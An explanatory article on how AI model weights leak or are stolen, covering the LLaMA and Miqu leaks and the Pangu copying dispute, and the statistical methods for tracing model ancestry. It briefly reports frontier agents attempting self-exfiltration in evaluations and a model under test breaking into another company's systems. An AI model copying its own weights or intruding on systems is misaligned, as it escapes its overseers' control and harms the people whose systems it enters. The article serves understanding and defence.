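# Whether a Capable AI Model Has Already Been Released Without Authorisation, and How Anyone Would Know

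## What would count as an unauthorised release

An unauthorised release of an AI model occurs when somebody copies, publishes or runs the model without its developer's permission. The term covers posting a model's file on a public download site, using a model through a stolen password, and training a chatbot to imitate a rival's. Each leaves different evidence. Whether a capable model has already been released without authorisation depends on which of these events is meant and how good a model must be to count as capable.

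### Weights, checkpoints and servers

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions are good. When a user types a question, software splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns them into numbers and puts those through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the same weights until the answer is complete.

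A file of weights is therefore very nearly the whole model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, lists only two other things that someone with a copy would need. One is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, which specifies the layers and how they connect. A thief avoids the much larger cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

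The missing architecture may not be much of an obstacle. RAND thinks that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Participants in an online forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, are less sure how much a thief could infer. One expects the file to list the size, and probably the name, of each block of numbers, which would reveal a good deal. Another guesses that rebuilding an unfamiliar design from such a list could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years. The thread also includes the more practical suggestion that anyone who can reach the weights can very likely reach part of the code as well.

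Hardware is a firmer limit. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running the largest freely downloadable models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so misuse is mostly limited to well-resourced actors. The same should hold for a stolen model of similar size.

A developer has more than one such file, because training a large model takes weeks or months and the developer saves the weights at intervals. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Further training then turns a raw checkpoint into a product, for instance by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. The version that gets out may therefore be old or unfinished, and harder to recognise because the public knows the model in another form. RAND says the weights of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, are terabytes in size, and expects this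 to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. But copying leaves the original in place, so a developer won't discover a theft by finding the weights missing.

Most users never handle a model's weights. The developer loads them onto inference servers, the machines that run the model, and users send requests over a network through an app or an API (an application programming interface, which lets other programs send requests). The developer can keep logs and place filters around the model to block harmful requests, but these are not part of the weights. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, notes that a thief could run the model without the safeguards its developer applies to the commercial version. A stolen copy would keep any refusals trained into the weights, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,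 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo the safeguards of any model.

### Six kinds of event

A leak makes the weights public against the developer's wishes, as happened to Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Anyone who downloads the file has a complete working copy. The developer can ask hosting sites to take the file down, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that such removals hold back many casual users. A leak still cannot be undone, because removals don't affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

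Weight theft puts the same file into private hands. The developer can fix the weakness the thief used, but cannot get the copy back or check that the thief has deleted it. Theft and leak are much the same for whoever holds the file, but theft is harder for others to detect. Anyone can find a leaked file, while a stolen one may show up only in the developer's own logs, or not at all. This distinction also explains how two published findings that seem to clash can both be right. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025.

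Unauthorised access means that people use a model and obtain its answers without permission, while the weights stay where they are. The usual routes are stolen API keys and servers left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a tool that searches for such servers and then has the model plan break-ins while the server's owner pays for the computing. Frontier developers are also exposed. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) recounts how a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Of the six events, this is the one a developer can most nearly undo.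 It can stop the use by cancelling the key or closing the account, but it cannot take back the answers already given.

Distillation also goes through the API, but here a company sends another developer's model a very large number of requests to train its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights and may have a different architecture, but it behaves to some degree like the original. The original developer can ban the accounts but cannot delete the new model. US security agencies say that six AI firms based in China did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Whether this counts as a release is debatable, since nobody outside the original developer holds the original model itself.

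A model can also act outside its permitted environment while its weights stay where they are. Many models now work as agents, which means that software runs the model's output as commands on a computer and feeds the results back. Those commands can reach machines that the developer never meant the agent to touch, even though the model itself still runs on the usual inference server. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) covers the best-known case, in which an OpenAI model under test broke into another company's systems. Such an intrusion does not by itself give the victim, or anybody else, a copy of the model, though reports of it can easily suggest that the model has left the developer's servers. The developer can end the intrusion by switching off those servers, but the damage remains.

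In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to a machine that its developer does not control. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) groups this with theft by people, since a rogue human and a rogue AI could each make an unauthorised copy. The grouping seems right as far as the result goes, because in both cases a complete copy is outside and the developer would have to find every machine that holds one to undo the release. However, a copy that no person is looking after has to find somewhere to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) names this as a barrier, because the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than smaller ones. The paper also notes that frontier agents have already attempted self-exfiltration in controlled evaluations, which is evidence of what models will try in a test,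 not evidence that a copy has escaped. The models that replicated in the paper's own experiments were already publicly available, so no secret weights escaped there either.

### Open-weight and API-only models

Many developers publish their weights on purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through apps and APIs, to weights that anyone may download. For unauthorised release, the important distinction is between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and API-only models, which users reach over a network.

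| | Open-weight model | API-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Anyone with enough hardware | The developer and the cloud companies it chooses |
| Who sees how people use it | Whoever runs that particular copy | The developer or the cloud company |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | No, existing copies go on working | Yes, from one user or from all |
| What an outsider can inspect | The weights and the answers | The answers only |

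Casper and colleagues illustrate the third row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on servers it controlled, and went back to the previous version after the update was found to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer also can't ban people who misuse a downloaded model, because they have no account with it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic was recently able to ban and report accounts that had misused Claude partly because Claude runs on a closed system that Anthropic oversees.

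The fourth row matters for detection. An outsider who suspects that one model derives from another can compare their weights directly if both are open-weight. If either is available only through an API, the outsider can compare only their answers, which may be similar for innocent reasons.

The weights of an "API-only" model may still leave the developer's premises, because developers also sell access through cloud companies, whose data centres then hold a copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps the models in its Bedrock service in accounts set up for the purpose, one per developer in each region. Amazon staff own and operate these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. Amazon also does not share customers' requests or the models' answers with the developers, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For some models the developer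 requires human review of how customers use them, and Amazon does the reviewing, as AWS's *Data retention* sets out. The developer permits all of this, so it is not an unauthorised release. But more than one organisation has to guard the same weights, and the logs that would show misuse, or possibly a theft, may belong to a company other than the one that trained the model.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the idea of an unauthorised copy loses most of its meaning. RAND leaves such models out of its study because securing particular copies no longer has any value. There are two exceptions. First, weights can get out before the planned date or beyond the intended group, which is a leak like any other as long as the developer has not opened them to everybody. Second, a licence can forbid things that the download makes possible. Meta's Llama models, for example, are free to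 download but come with restrictive conditions. A company that ignores those conditions has broken the licence, which may matter a great deal to the developer, but it has not obtained anything that was out of reach before.

Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again. A leak therefore makes an API-only model permanently much like an open-weight one, by somebody else's decision. Bengio and colleagues add that this may happen without any of the precautions a developer might take before publishing.

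### How capable is "capable"

RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. It is most useful to define a capable model relative to its time too, as one close to the frontier, because any fixed level of ability would soon include models that everybody can download.

Whether a leaked model counts as capable depends on which year's frontier it is compared with. RAND cites press reports of two leaks, LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. At least one of them was capable by the standards of its time, so a capable model had been released without authorisation by early 2024 at the latest. Neither comes close to the frontier of 2026. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so anyone can now lawfully download a model much stronger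 than either. The two leaks are therefore not evidence that a model that would give its holder an advantage today has been released without authorisation.

Delaney and Acharya point out that developers use their best models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model good enough to win a gold medal in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and did not plan to release it for months. They argue that a rival who wanted to catch up would need to steal an unreleased model like that one, not one already on sale. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes such a theft as at least as hard as stealing the weights of a released model. Outsiders would also find it harder to recognise a suspected copy, because they would have no public version to compare it with.

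## LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024: leaked weights that surfaced in public

Two strong language models have leaked to the public after their developers shared them with a limited group. Meta's LLaMA appeared on a message board in March 2023, and Miqu, which turned out to be a Mistral model, appeared on a download site in January 2024. Each file seems to have come from someone who had received it legitimately, so the leaks reveal little about how well the developers guarded their own servers.

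### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 2023) described this as "publicly releasing" the model as part of the company's commitment to open science, but people had to apply for access. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta decided on each application separately (AIwire, 2023). Successful applicants got a link to download the weights and ran them on their own machines. LLaMA was therefore neither API-only nor open-weight. Meta (2023) later counted more than 100,000 requests for access.

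On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The post contained a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of from a central server, so no single company can switch it off. The link spread quickly, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that a user proposed adding it to Meta's own page for the LLaMA code.

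Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared a file labelled LLaMA on 4chan with the official version and told The Verge that the two matched. This is about the easiest way to authenticate a leak, since a computer can check two supposedly identical files byte by byte. But it requires a genuine copy, and outsiders had one only because Meta had been giving them out. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's authenticity or origin, conceding only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

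In *llama-dl*, the independent researcher Shawn Presser, who posts as shawwn, noted that the torrent also held a clue to its source. It included a download script with the private link Meta had sent to the applicant who leaked the weights. The link still worked a day or so after the leak and was much faster than the torrent. Presser published a script that used it to download all four sizes of LLaMA, about 235 gigabytes, in 98 minutes. Meta shut the link off a couple of hours later. By then Presser had copied everything to other storage, and he changed the script to download from there.

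Meta tried to have such copies removed. On 20 March a firm acting for the company sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). The notice named Presser's repository and asserted Meta's copyright in LLaMA, which came close to the confirmation that Meta had refused to give The Verge. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, nearly all of them other users' copies of Presser's. Meta also asked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to remove a page that it considered an unauthorised distribution. A staff member posting there as osanseviero announced the request in *Legal issue(s)*.

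Presser's repository held a script that pointed to weights stored elsewhere. Taking down 403 copies of the repository removed those copies of the script but not the weights, and the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

People who downloaded LLaMA could not necessarily use it. It was a raw model that continued text, without the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot follow instructions. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint, because most people don't own machines that can run the largest version. But they could rent one, and by 5 March Presser was quoting a user who was running the 65-billion-parameter model (the parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights) on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour. The user had managed this by quantising the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. This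 makes the file smaller but the model somewhat less accurate.

Opinions on the danger differed from the start. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that no documented cases had followed earlier warnings of this kind. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley could still list only fairly modest uses (U.S. Senate, 2023). People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and withdrawn soon after release because it gave wrong and troubling answers.

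Alpaca is weak evidence of what the leak made possible, because Stanford's researchers were the kind of people Meta meant to have LLaMA. According to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*, they held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. More models were built from LLaMA that spring, but the approved copies and the torrent contained the same files, so a model being based on LLaMA does not show which source its makers used.

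The senators mainly objected to Meta's decision to send the weights out at all. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how few protections it had. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. The senators have a point about foreseeability, but the release was still unauthorised. Meta's licence did not allow recipients to post the weights, and Meta tried to have them removed.

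In March, Meta told reporters that the leak would not make it give up open research, according to Fortune (2023). On 18 July, Meta (2023) announced LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which was free for commercial use as well as research and included weights for both a raw model and a conversational one. The leaked LLaMA was therefore the best model of its kind that an unapproved user could get for about four and a half months, until Llama 2 was released.

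Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called LLaMA the first proprietary AI model of a major technology firm to leak to the public. In October 2022, somebody had broken into the code repositories of a smaller firm, NovelAI, which runs a subscription service for generating stories and images, and its image model then spread as a torrent. That model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public, so the leak is relevant here mainly because it did begin with a break-in.

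### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user called miqudev uploaded three quantised versions of one model to Hugging Face under the name *miqu-1-70b*. The files were 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. The "70b" means 70 billion parameters, which would take up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so even the largest file was almost two thirds smaller than the original. VentureBeat reports that someone posted a link on 4chan the same day.

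Nobody had announced such a model, so users had to work out what it was. The first clue was the uploader's description on the download page, headed *miqu 70b*, which gave the prompt format as "Mistral". A prompt format is the set of markers that separates a user's question from the model's answer, and developers choose their own. A model trained on one format tends to work badly with another, so the format suggests who trained the model, although anyone can train a model on Mistral's format. The name was a second clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

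Users also compared Miqu's answers with those of Mistral-Medium. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Mistral offered this model only through an API and claimed it was competitive with GPT-4. Dataconomy (2024) reported that by 30 January one user had asked both models the same questions and found that Miqu phrased its answers identically, even in Russian. This is suggestive, but two models can answer alike because they learned from the same data or because one trained on the other's output. Nobody outside Mistral and its customers had Mistral's weights to compare with, so the direct check that Di Ferrante had made on LLaMA was impossible.

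On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2 so the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The first and longest stage of training finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B, its first public model, in September 2023.

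So the users were nearly right. Miqu came from Mistral, but it was an older model than Mistral-Medium. Mistral was known for releasing models as bare torrents without explanation, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* records some users' theory that the company had leaked this one itself. That theory was wrong by Mensch's account, which is all the public has to go on. Testing the files could not have settled the question, because weights can show where a model comes from but not whether anyone had permission to publish it.

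Mistral reacted quite differently from Meta. Mensch proposed a change to the upload's description under the heading *Might consider attribution*, but he did not ask for the files to come down, and they were still there in April 2025. Other users had meanwhile converted the quantised weights back to the usual two-byte format, which does not restore the lost precision but makes further training easier, and built new models from them. One of these, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, stacks repeated layers of Miqu into a model of 103 billion parameters, with Miqu openly credited as its source. It was still online in August 2026, two and a half years after the leak.

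### What a customer's watermark can prove

Mensch's mention of a watermark suggests a way to trace a leak to its source, but he did not explain how the mark worked, whether each customer had a different one, or whether Mistral had used it to find the employee. A watermark would explain how Mistral identified the customer within about three days, but so would a confession or a version that only one customer had received.

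A developer could, in principle, trace a leak to a customer by marking each customer's copy of the model. Suppose it secretly picks 1,000 of the model's billions of weights and, for each customer, shifts every one of them slightly up or down in a random pattern that it records. The changes are too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. If a copy leaks, the developer compares those 1,000 weights with the original and looks for the customer whose pattern matches.

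An uninvolved customer's pattern would match the file in about 500 places by chance, and would almost never reach 600. The pattern of the customer whose copy leaked would match in all 1,000. Even if the leaker had since altered the file and scrambled half of the nudges, that pattern would still match in about 750 places, because 500 nudges would survive and about half of the rest would match by chance. The developer could therefore name the customer with very little risk of a false match.

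Quantising might scramble more than half, because rounding erases any change to a weight that is much smaller than the rounding step. One commenter under *Might consider attribution* asked whether the leaker had evaded the watermark this way. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners an already quantised version, which fits Mensch's wording. In that case Mistral would have needed a mark that survived its own rounding, or one added afterwards. Neither commenter offered evidence, and an outsider cannot test for a mark without knowing what to look for.

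Even a perfect match shows only that the file descends from the copy delivered to a particular customer. It cannot show which employee took it, whether a hacker stole it from the customer's servers, or how many other people received it before it became public. If all customers got the same mark, a match would show only that the model was Mistral's. Two customers who compared their copies could also find the weights that differed and alter them to obscure the marks. Only the developer holds the list of patterns, so everyone else has to trust its reading unless it shows the list to a neutral examiner.

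LLaMA's leaker accidentally left a similar trace. If Meta kept records of which link it sent to whom, the link in the torrent identified an applicant's account. A link is easier to read than a watermark, but also easier to avoid leaving, since the leaker could have deleted the script and shared only the weights. It would also be easy to fake, because a leaker who had obtained another applicant's link could have included it instead.

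The developer can read either kind of mark only if it has a copy of the leaked file or, for marks that show up in a model's answers, access to the suspect model. A watermark can therefore help identify who leaked a model once the leak is known, but it can't be used to detect the leak.

### Were they frontier models?

The footnote to RAND's count of "at least one known case (and arguably two)" cites VentureBeat's article on Miqu and The Verge's on LLaMA, but doesn't specify which case is certain and which is arguable. Both leaks were irreversible, but whether both models were among the most capable of their time needs more checking.

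LLaMA has the better claim. *LLaMA*, Meta's paper introducing the models, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size, and that the largest version was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, two of the best models that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had described in public. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and early users were less impressed. Presser thought LLaMA was probably not up to OpenAI's standard. But CyberScoop called it the most powerful language model available to the public, meaning one that people could download, which seems fair for March 2023.

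OpenAI released GPT-4 later the same month, so it must already have had the model when LLaMA leaked. LLaMA arguably meets RAND's definition of a frontier model, but only if unreleased models don't count. Either way, it was one of the most capable models of its time.

The evidence for Miqu is thinner. TechBriefly (2024) reported a user's run of EQ-Bench, a test of how well models understand emotions in dialogue, in which Miqu scored 83.5, second only to GPT-4. The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, and that in some it beat Mistral-Medium. Volunteers produced these results within days, and a single benchmark of emotional understanding is weak evidence of ability in mathematics or programming. Miqu approached but did not match GPT-4, which had by then been the leading model for ten months. Mensch called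 Miqu old and hinted that Mistral was preparing better models.

LLaMA is therefore probably the clear case and Miqu the arguable one, though RAND may have meant the reverse. The count also dates from 2024 and doesn't cover anything since.

Neither leak tested RAND's expectation that the size of frontier models would make copying easier to notice. All four LLaMA models together totalled less than a quarter of a terabyte, and at the speed Presser reached, Miqu's largest file would take about twenty minutes to download. More importantly, the developers had themselves sent the weights to outsiders. Monitoring on Meta's servers would have recorded a download by an approved applicant, and the leak happened later, on a computer Meta did not control.

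### Known because somebody published them

In both cases the first public sign of the leak was the posted file. Users noticed LLaMA almost at once, and Mensch confirmed the Miqu leak three days after the upload. Both times are counted from publication rather than from when the weights were copied. Miqu's main training had finished four months before it appeared, and Mistral had distributed the model, in Mensch's words, "quite openly". The employee may have had a copy for an hour or for most of those four months, and other recipients may have passed on their copies without posting them. LLaMA was posted at most a week after it was copied, but many more people could have leaked it.

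Even a published model might go unrecognised. Unlike LLaMA, Miqu was not posted under its own name, and it drew attention because it performed surprisingly well and its uploader had all but named Mistral in the description. A weaker model, or one posted with a generic prompt format, could have stayed on Hugging Face among the many variants of Llama 2 without anyone asking where it came from. A statistical comparison of the weights, like the one critics used in the 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, might have shown that it descended from Llama 2, but so did thousands of legitimate models.

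RAND's count has this bias too, because it rests on two news articles about models that people had posted. Whoever posted LLaMA or Miqu wanted other people to have it, but a thief who kept the file private would not appear in the count. "At least one" is therefore the right phrase, since the count can show that strong models leak but not how often models get out.

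## The Pangu dispute of 2025: testing whether one model was copied from another

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published the weights of a language model, Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Anyone could download both models, so HonestAGI could compare their weights, whereas users had mostly compared answers in the case of Miqu.

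### What HonestAGI measured

HonestAGI set out its case in a paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. The paper lists six names, with "Honest AGI Community" as the only affiliation. Zhang (2025) reports on the news site TMTPost that the post's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Qwen2.5-14B has 14 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Pangu has 72 billion and is a mixture of experts (the "MoE" in its name), meaning its layers contain several alternative blocks of weights and each token passes through only some of them. A developer can make such a model cheaply by copying the blocks of a smaller one and training the result further. HonestAGI accused Huawei of using this method, known as upcycling.

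To test for copying, Yoon and colleagues compared the models' attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which control how each layer draws on earlier tokens. For each matrix in each layer, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. This gave a curve for each type of matrix, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves so that only the shape counted, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves, which is 1 if the shapes are identical and around 0 if they have nothing in common.

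Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave the expected result for several models of known parentage. For example, the curves of a Llama model that Nvidia had fine-tuned were almost identical to those of the original, and a mixture-of-experts model documented as upcycled from a smaller model still resembled it.

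Zhang reports that HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the code that runs a model is separate from its weights, and a company can reuse a rival's code with a model it has trained from scratch.

### Huawei's denial and the problem of false positives

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab said on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The lab also called Pangu the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei acknowledged using open-source code and insisted that it had licensed and marked all of it properly. Using open-source code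 would explain the copyright notice but not the correlation.

Critics objected that the same measurement also gives high scores to models with no common origin. If so, Pangu's score of 0.927 is weak evidence of copying. HonestAGI's own figures lend the objection some support. Within the Qwen family, Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9, which they attributed to natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. Pangu's score is therefore far above that of the typical pair but only slightly above those of the highest Qwen pairs. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a later paper on tracing ancestry, also found that the method partly saturates on models from the same series, with scores bunching near the maximum.

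Each curve also has only a few dozen points, one per layer, and neighbouring points tend to be similar. Two smooth curves that both rise towards the last layer will correlate strongly whether or not one model was copied from the other. Yoon and colleagues tested their correlations for statistical significance, but the standard test treats the points as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

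How the pair was chosen also matters, because twelve models make 66 pairs. If all the models were unrelated and each pair had an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match would be about 48%. This is less of a problem if HonestAGI suspected Pangu before making the comparison.

However, the method did well in an independent trial. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compared it with several alternatives on LeaFBench, a benchmark for such methods. The method classified 99.6% of cases correctly and, at a false positive rate of 1%, identified 99.2% of the related pairs. High scores for unrelated models therefore seem uncommon, at least among the models in that benchmark.

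One of HonestAGI's arguments is circular. Yoon and colleagues say the fingerprint is robust because it survived Pangu's training on 13 trillion tokens (15 trillion in the paper's conclusion). But it survived that training only if Pangu descends from Qwen, which is the point in dispute.

HonestAGI's analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) present a tool for tracing the ancestry of models, which they built partly in response to this dispute. They say no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers, and they blame the lack of a maintained tool, which left such investigations to people with the skills and spare time. Access to the models can't have been the obstacle, since both were public, and the calculation is simple. Their range of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models comes from HonestAGI's paper, so it is not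 a second measurement.

The accusation remains unproven. A correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to run a stronger test, and several are possible when both sets of weights are available.

### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest test is to line up the two models' weights, number by number, and calculate their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the two lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a quantised copy of Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998. They got 0.003 when they compared the copy with an unrelated model of the same shape.

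The gap is so wide because training starts from random numbers. Two independent lists of billions of random numbers almost never point in the same direction, and ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can show this from a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes, and takes around two minutes.

Direct comparison requires matrices of the same shape, and anyone who wants to hide a copy can defeat it by reordering the weights.

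### Matching units after reordering

Besides attention matrices, each layer has a feed-forward block of thousands of hidden units. Each unit takes in numbers through one set of weights and passes its result on through another. If a block had three units stored in the order A, B, C, someone copying the model could store them as C, A, B, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights moved with it. The copy would add up the same terms in a different order and give the same answers. But a direct comparison with the original would match C with A, A with B and B with C, and show no resemblance.

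Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* by matching the units first. They calculate how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If one model descends from the other and nobody has reordered its units, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random.

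A reordered copy would also produce a pairing that looks random, so when Zhu and colleagues suspect a disguised copy, they match the units twice. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. They conjecture that reordering one set without the other would generally change the model's answers. They therefore pair the units once by the results of the first set and once by the results of the second. The two pairings agree if one model is a copy of the other, even if someone has shuffled the units, but agree no more than chance would predict if the models are unrelated.

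Zhang and Goldstein start from a different part of the model, the embedding table, which gives each token its own list of numbers. Their method uses the tokens both models share to find the rotation that best lines up the two tables, then looks for the reordering closest to that rotation. It can handle models with different vocabularies, which would matter for Pangu because its tokens differ from Qwen's.

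They calculate the probability that an alignment arose by chance as

p = d! × exp(−t²/2)

where d is the length of each token's list and t measures how well the tables line up, with a maximum of d for a perfect match. The factor d! is the number of possible reorderings, and it corrects for having picked the best of them. With d = 1,000, t has to reach about 109 before the formula gives anything below 1. At t = 200, still only a fifth of the maximum, p is already around 10⁻⁶¹¹⁸. Long lists make even a partial alignment practically impossible to explain as coincidence.

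### How 99 shuffles give a p-value

The p in that formula is a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the two models were independent. HonestAGI's argument depended on knowing how similar unrelated models usually are, which its critics disputed. Zhu and colleagues found a way to calculate a p-value without knowing this.

They first measure the similarity between models A and B. Then they randomly shuffle A's hidden units 99 times, in a way that leaves its answers unchanged, and measure the similarity after each shuffle. Standard training treats all the hidden units in a block alike, so it is equally likely to leave them in any order. If A is independent of B, each of the 100 scores (the original and the 99 shuffled ones) is therefore equally likely to be the highest.

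Suppose the original beats all 99 shuffles. An independent model would do that one time in a hundred, so

p = (1 + 0) / (99 + 1) = 1/100

The 0 is the number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the original. Had there been four, p would be 5/100.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 and eight other models of the same design. Four of the eight descend from Llama 2, and each got a p-value of 0.01. The other four are independent, and their p-values ranged from 0.26 to 0.98. The lowest possible p-value with 99 shuffles is 0.01, so a nearly identical copy and a distant descendant get the same result. Using 9,999 shuffles would lower that minimum to 1/10,000 but take about a hundred times as much computing.

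The matching method avoids this limit because mathematicians already know how often a random pairing will resemble the original order to any given degree. Zhu and colleagues calculate a p-value for each layer and combine them. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models, they identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's usual number format (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). Comparing the leaked Miqu model with Llama 2 gave the same result, which confirms what Mistral's chief executive had said about Miqu's origin.

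They also ran the most important control for false positives, training two models with the same design on the same data but with different random starting weights and data order. Four tests at four stages of training gave 16 p-values, the lowest of which was 0.027. One value that low among 16 is unremarkable, so sharing a design and training data does not by itself produce a match. There is no such assurance for HonestAGI's curves, which might reflect how a developer trains its models as well as which weights it started from.

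The mathematical guarantee covers only the version of the test that assumes nobody has disguised the copy. Zhu and colleagues have not proved that the version with two pairings gives valid p-values, but they have evidence that it does. On 141 pairs of unrelated models, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be.

### Further training, pruning and merging

Someone who takes a model will usually change it, if only to make it more useful. *REEF* (2024) found that comparing weights directly failed for a descendant of Llama 2 fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens. A more robust form of weight comparison gave a similarity of 0.50 after 13 billion tokens of further training and 0.26 after 500 billion. The paper's own method compares the numbers that two models produce internally when they process the same text. It still gave a similarity of 0.9962 between Llama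 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model built by training Llama 2 on about 700 billion more tokens.

Zhu and colleagues also detected Llemma, even with a simple measure of the distance between weights that earlier researchers had dismissed as unreliable. The measure probably worked here because they used shuffled versions for comparison. After long training, a unit's weights may be far from their starting values, but they are still closer to those values than to the weights of a unit picked at random. Zhang and Goldstein report very strong results even after trillions of additional tokens. If they are right, the training Huawei describes would not necessarily have hidden a Qwen ancestor from their test.

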